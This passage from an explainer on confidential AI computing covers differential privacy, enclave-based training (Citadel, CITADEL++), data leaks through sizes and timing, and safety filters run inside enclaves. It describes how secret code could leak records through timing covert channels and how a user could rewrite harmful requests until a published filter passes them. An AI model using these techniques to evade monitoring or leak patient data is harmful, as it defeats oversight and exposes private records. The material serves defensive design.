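The main defence is differential privacy, applied this time to training records instead of prompts. Let M be the training method, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if

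Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts with even odds that a patient's record was used can reach at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certainty. That is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. The last of these promises almost nothing, though real attacks may do worse than the limit allows.

Answers can also expose data that another party supplied for the same computation. In Duddu and He's system, several parties give private documents to a language model in an enclave and ask questions about them. A physician might ask whether a patient's symptoms fit stable angina, and the model might quote details from the patient's note in its reply. Duddu and He train the model not to repeat sensitive passages. A monitor inside the enclave then checks each answer and has it paraphrased if it still reveals sensitive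 information. They report negligible leakage and say performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. They tested attackers who knew the defence, but tests, unlike a proof, can't rule out a better attack.

### Secret code that smuggles data out

Separate ownership can create a conflict over the code, because the company may want to keep its training code secret as well as its weights, while the hospital wants to read any code that touches its scans.

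Training makes this worse because the company receives the updated model. One of the image models tested in *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) has 1.25 million weights, and each training image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A single update therefore has room for about 400 complete images. Dishonest code could write scans into the update even if the encryption and attestation worked correctly.

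Citadel splits the program between three kinds of enclave:

1. Each hospital has its own enclave, which calculates how its scans should change the weights. The hospital can read this code, but the weights and settings appear only as placeholders until the enclave has passed attestation.
2. The company has an enclave that merges the hospitals' updates into the model. Its code stays secret.
3. An enclave with public code gives the hospitals random masks that add up to zero, so the company's enclave sees only the total.

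Suppose three hospitals calculate changes of 4, 7 and 1 to one weight, then add masks of 20, −35 and 15. The company's enclave receives 24, −28 and 16. These add up to 12, the correct total, but none of them reveals a hospital's own number.

Training inside enclaves took 1.09 to 1.73 times as long as with the same software outside them. The largest model, which had only 15.9 million weights, slowed down most.

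Inspecting the code doesn't reveal everything about the model, because its weights stay secret. Zhang and colleagues concede that a company could in theory design a model that preserves its inputs. They suggest either sending the trained model straight to an enclave, so that the company never gets a readable copy, or asking a neutral body to check the model.

Collusion is another weakness. If two of the hospitals gave the company their scans, it could calculate their 7 and 1 and subtract them from the total of 12 to get the third hospital's 4. Zhang and colleagues argue that code review prevents collusion, but this calculation needs no extra code in the hospitals' enclaves. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) lists collusion among Citadel's gaps.

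CITADEL++ lets the model owner keep all its training code secret and treats that code as hostile. A public program starts the code inside a protected virtual machine and is the only program the code can communicate with. Each round of training uses a fresh process with a clean file system and only that round's records, so the code can't collect data over time. The public program masks the results before they leave.

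The masks now add up to random noise instead of zero. With masks of 20, −35 and 17, the company's enclave gets a total of 14. If the company colludes with two hospitals, it calculates 6 for the third hospital instead of the correct 4, and it can't tell how much of that is noise. Training stops when the total privacy loss reaches the agreed limit. The service that holds the hospitals' keys discards them after use, which prevents the company from restarting training with the same scans.

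The sandbox added 3.6% to the running time when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer language model, and 44.3% for a tiny image model, where the fixed time for moving data in and out matters more. On ordinary processors, CITADEL++ was 7 to 543 times faster than Pencil, a cryptographic training system. The noise added for differential privacy makes larger models inaccurate when they are trained from scratch, so Chen and colleagues started from a model that others had already trained.

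The design doesn't fully block covert channels either. Secret code could finish a round late to signal a 1 and on time to signal a 0, and a host colluding with the company could time each round. Over 1,000 rounds, the length of the accuracy tests, that gives 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, which is enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. The public program could release every result on a fixed schedule, but then every round would take as long as the slowest.

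Running a finished model is safer than training one because only the hospital needs to receive the answer. If the program handles only HE ciphertexts, as in *Chex-Mix*, it can't read the scan even if its code is secret.

### Sizes, timing and access patterns

Every design leaves something visible to the host.

| Design | What the host can see | What this may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Message lengths, running time and memory addresses | How long a patient's notes are; whether a scan triggered a second, more detailed model |
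| HE | The number of ciphertexts and the sequence of operations | The model's layout |
| MPC | Layer sizes, the sequence of operations and the traffic for each | The model's layout and the length of the input |
| Enclave with an ordinary GPU | The size of every multiplication, and often the weights | The model's layout and the length of the input |

The model owner is left more exposed than the data owner. An enclave can keep the model's architecture out of the host's direct view, but a host computing under HE or MPC has to know which operation to run next.

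Padding hides the exact lengths of texts. If the software rounds every text up to the next power of two, texts of up to 4,096 tokens come in only 13 sizes and no text more than doubles in length. This adds little work in an enclave but can double the work under HE or MPC. Chat services that send each token as soon as it is ready also reveal the token's length through the size of its encrypted packet. Sending the whole answer at once avoids this, but the user has to wait.

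Searching a database reveals which records the program opens. Duddu and He avoid this by having the model read every record for every question and keep notes on the relevant ones. In a hospital with 10,000 patient notes, the model would have to read all 10,000 for each question, even if only one matched.

### Abuse that no operator can read

A host that can't read prompts can't look for people who are planning cyberattacks, suspend their accounts or review mistakes.

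Filters that judge one request at a time cannot catch misuse that shows only across several requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days from business customers who used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic predicted in its risk report that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

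Anthropic and OpenAI have both since looked for a compromise. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends the customer automated warnings. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can investigate the alert in their own records and share those records to appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

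In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the evidence and the provider to hold the alert. Gogia adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Leaving the evidence with the customer works if an employee misuses a company's account, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. An anonymous user of a decentralised network also has no employer who could investigate.

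### Putting the check inside the enclave

An enclave can run a safety filter on the readable prompt without showing the prompt to anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* proposes requiring such filters, access controls and audit logs for every model run. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* raises the possibility of requiring a safety classifier's signature before the model will run. *KNOX* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Inside protected processors and GPUs, it attaches a list of permitted actions to the user's prompt, blocks any other action and records the decision.

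In the hospital example, the company's key server could release the weights only to enclaves whose fingerprint covers the filter. The host then couldn't remove the filter without losing access to the model. This works only for secret weights, because if anyone can download the model, a user who wants to avoid the filter can pick a host that doesn't run one.

Whoever decides which fingerprints are acceptable controls the filter. In Anthropic's design that is the key server, though the company is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* goes further by giving both the provider and the customer a veto. They sign a joint plan specifying what the monitor may look for, and an open-source classifier carries it out in an enclave. Changing the plan requires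 new signatures from both.

The hospital would want to read the filter's code, but a published filter lets an attacker rewrite a harmful request in private until it passes. A secret filter could leak patient data through its alerts. If an alert can have ten categories and five levels of severity, each one carries up to 5.6 bits, so alerts on 1,000 requests could carry about 700 characters of a patient's record. Limiting the number of alerts would reduce the leak.

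#### The same check under HE or MPC

Under HE, a text filter would add little time relative to generating the answer. A filter the size of BERT-base would need about 25 seconds for 128 tokens, which is about a quarter of one percent of the 2.7 hours for a 100-token answer from Llama-3-8B. Checking a 2,000-token prompt in 16 pieces would take nearly seven minutes.

The harder problem is acting on the filter's result. Under HE, that result is encrypted with the user's key, so the operator can't read it. The host could multiply the answer by an encrypted number that is 1 for an acceptable request and 0 for a harmful one, which would blank the answers to harmful requests. But the operator wouldn't learn about the attempt, and the user could keep trying. A dishonest user could also encrypt numbers that no real text would produce and push the filter's polynomials outside the range where they work.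 Checking the answer is harder still, because in Yu and colleagues' system the user's computer decrypts each token before the host calculates the next.

MPC suits this better because the hosts can reveal only the verdict. But Zhu and colleagues' mixture of HE and MPC takes two minutes for BERT-base, which would suit a batch of documents, not a conversation.

### The case against such checks

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal and now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, thinks AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. The objection applies even if no employee reads a prompt, because an alert can still name someone. Changing only its instructions could make a filter that looks for bomb-making instructions look for the organisers of a protest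 instead.

A commenter on the forum version of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* similarly argues that little separates monitoring that respects privacy from monitoring that destroys it, and that some people will take any chance to get the second kind. A fair reply in the same discussion is that users already tell AI companies intimate things with only the companies' restraint to protect them, so a service with an attested filter would still improve on what most people have.

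Adding a filter is harder to defend when the service was private before. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, starts from the assumption behind encrypted messaging that only the participants can read a conversation. An enclave that reads messages for an AI model adds another reader, however well the hardware guards it, and a filter produces findings that the enclave can report.

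False alarms are also worse when nobody can look at the evidence. If a service handles a million requests a day and ten of them are harmful, a filter that is wrong 1% of the time raises about 10,000 false alarms a day to catch those ten. A provider that can't read the prompts to sort through the alarms has to suspend innocent people, trust users' explanations or ignore most of the alarms.

Joint signatures and public code would prevent a quiet change of purpose only if somebody keeps checking. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a recent test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs its models only in enclaves. If someone uses a planted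 secret, somebody must have obtained the prompt, but the test can't show at which step. Miller wants public logs of every attestation and code change, so that auditors can check afterwards what was running on a given day. Such logs would also show when a filter changed, though a hospital that depends on the model may have little choice but to sign the new plan.
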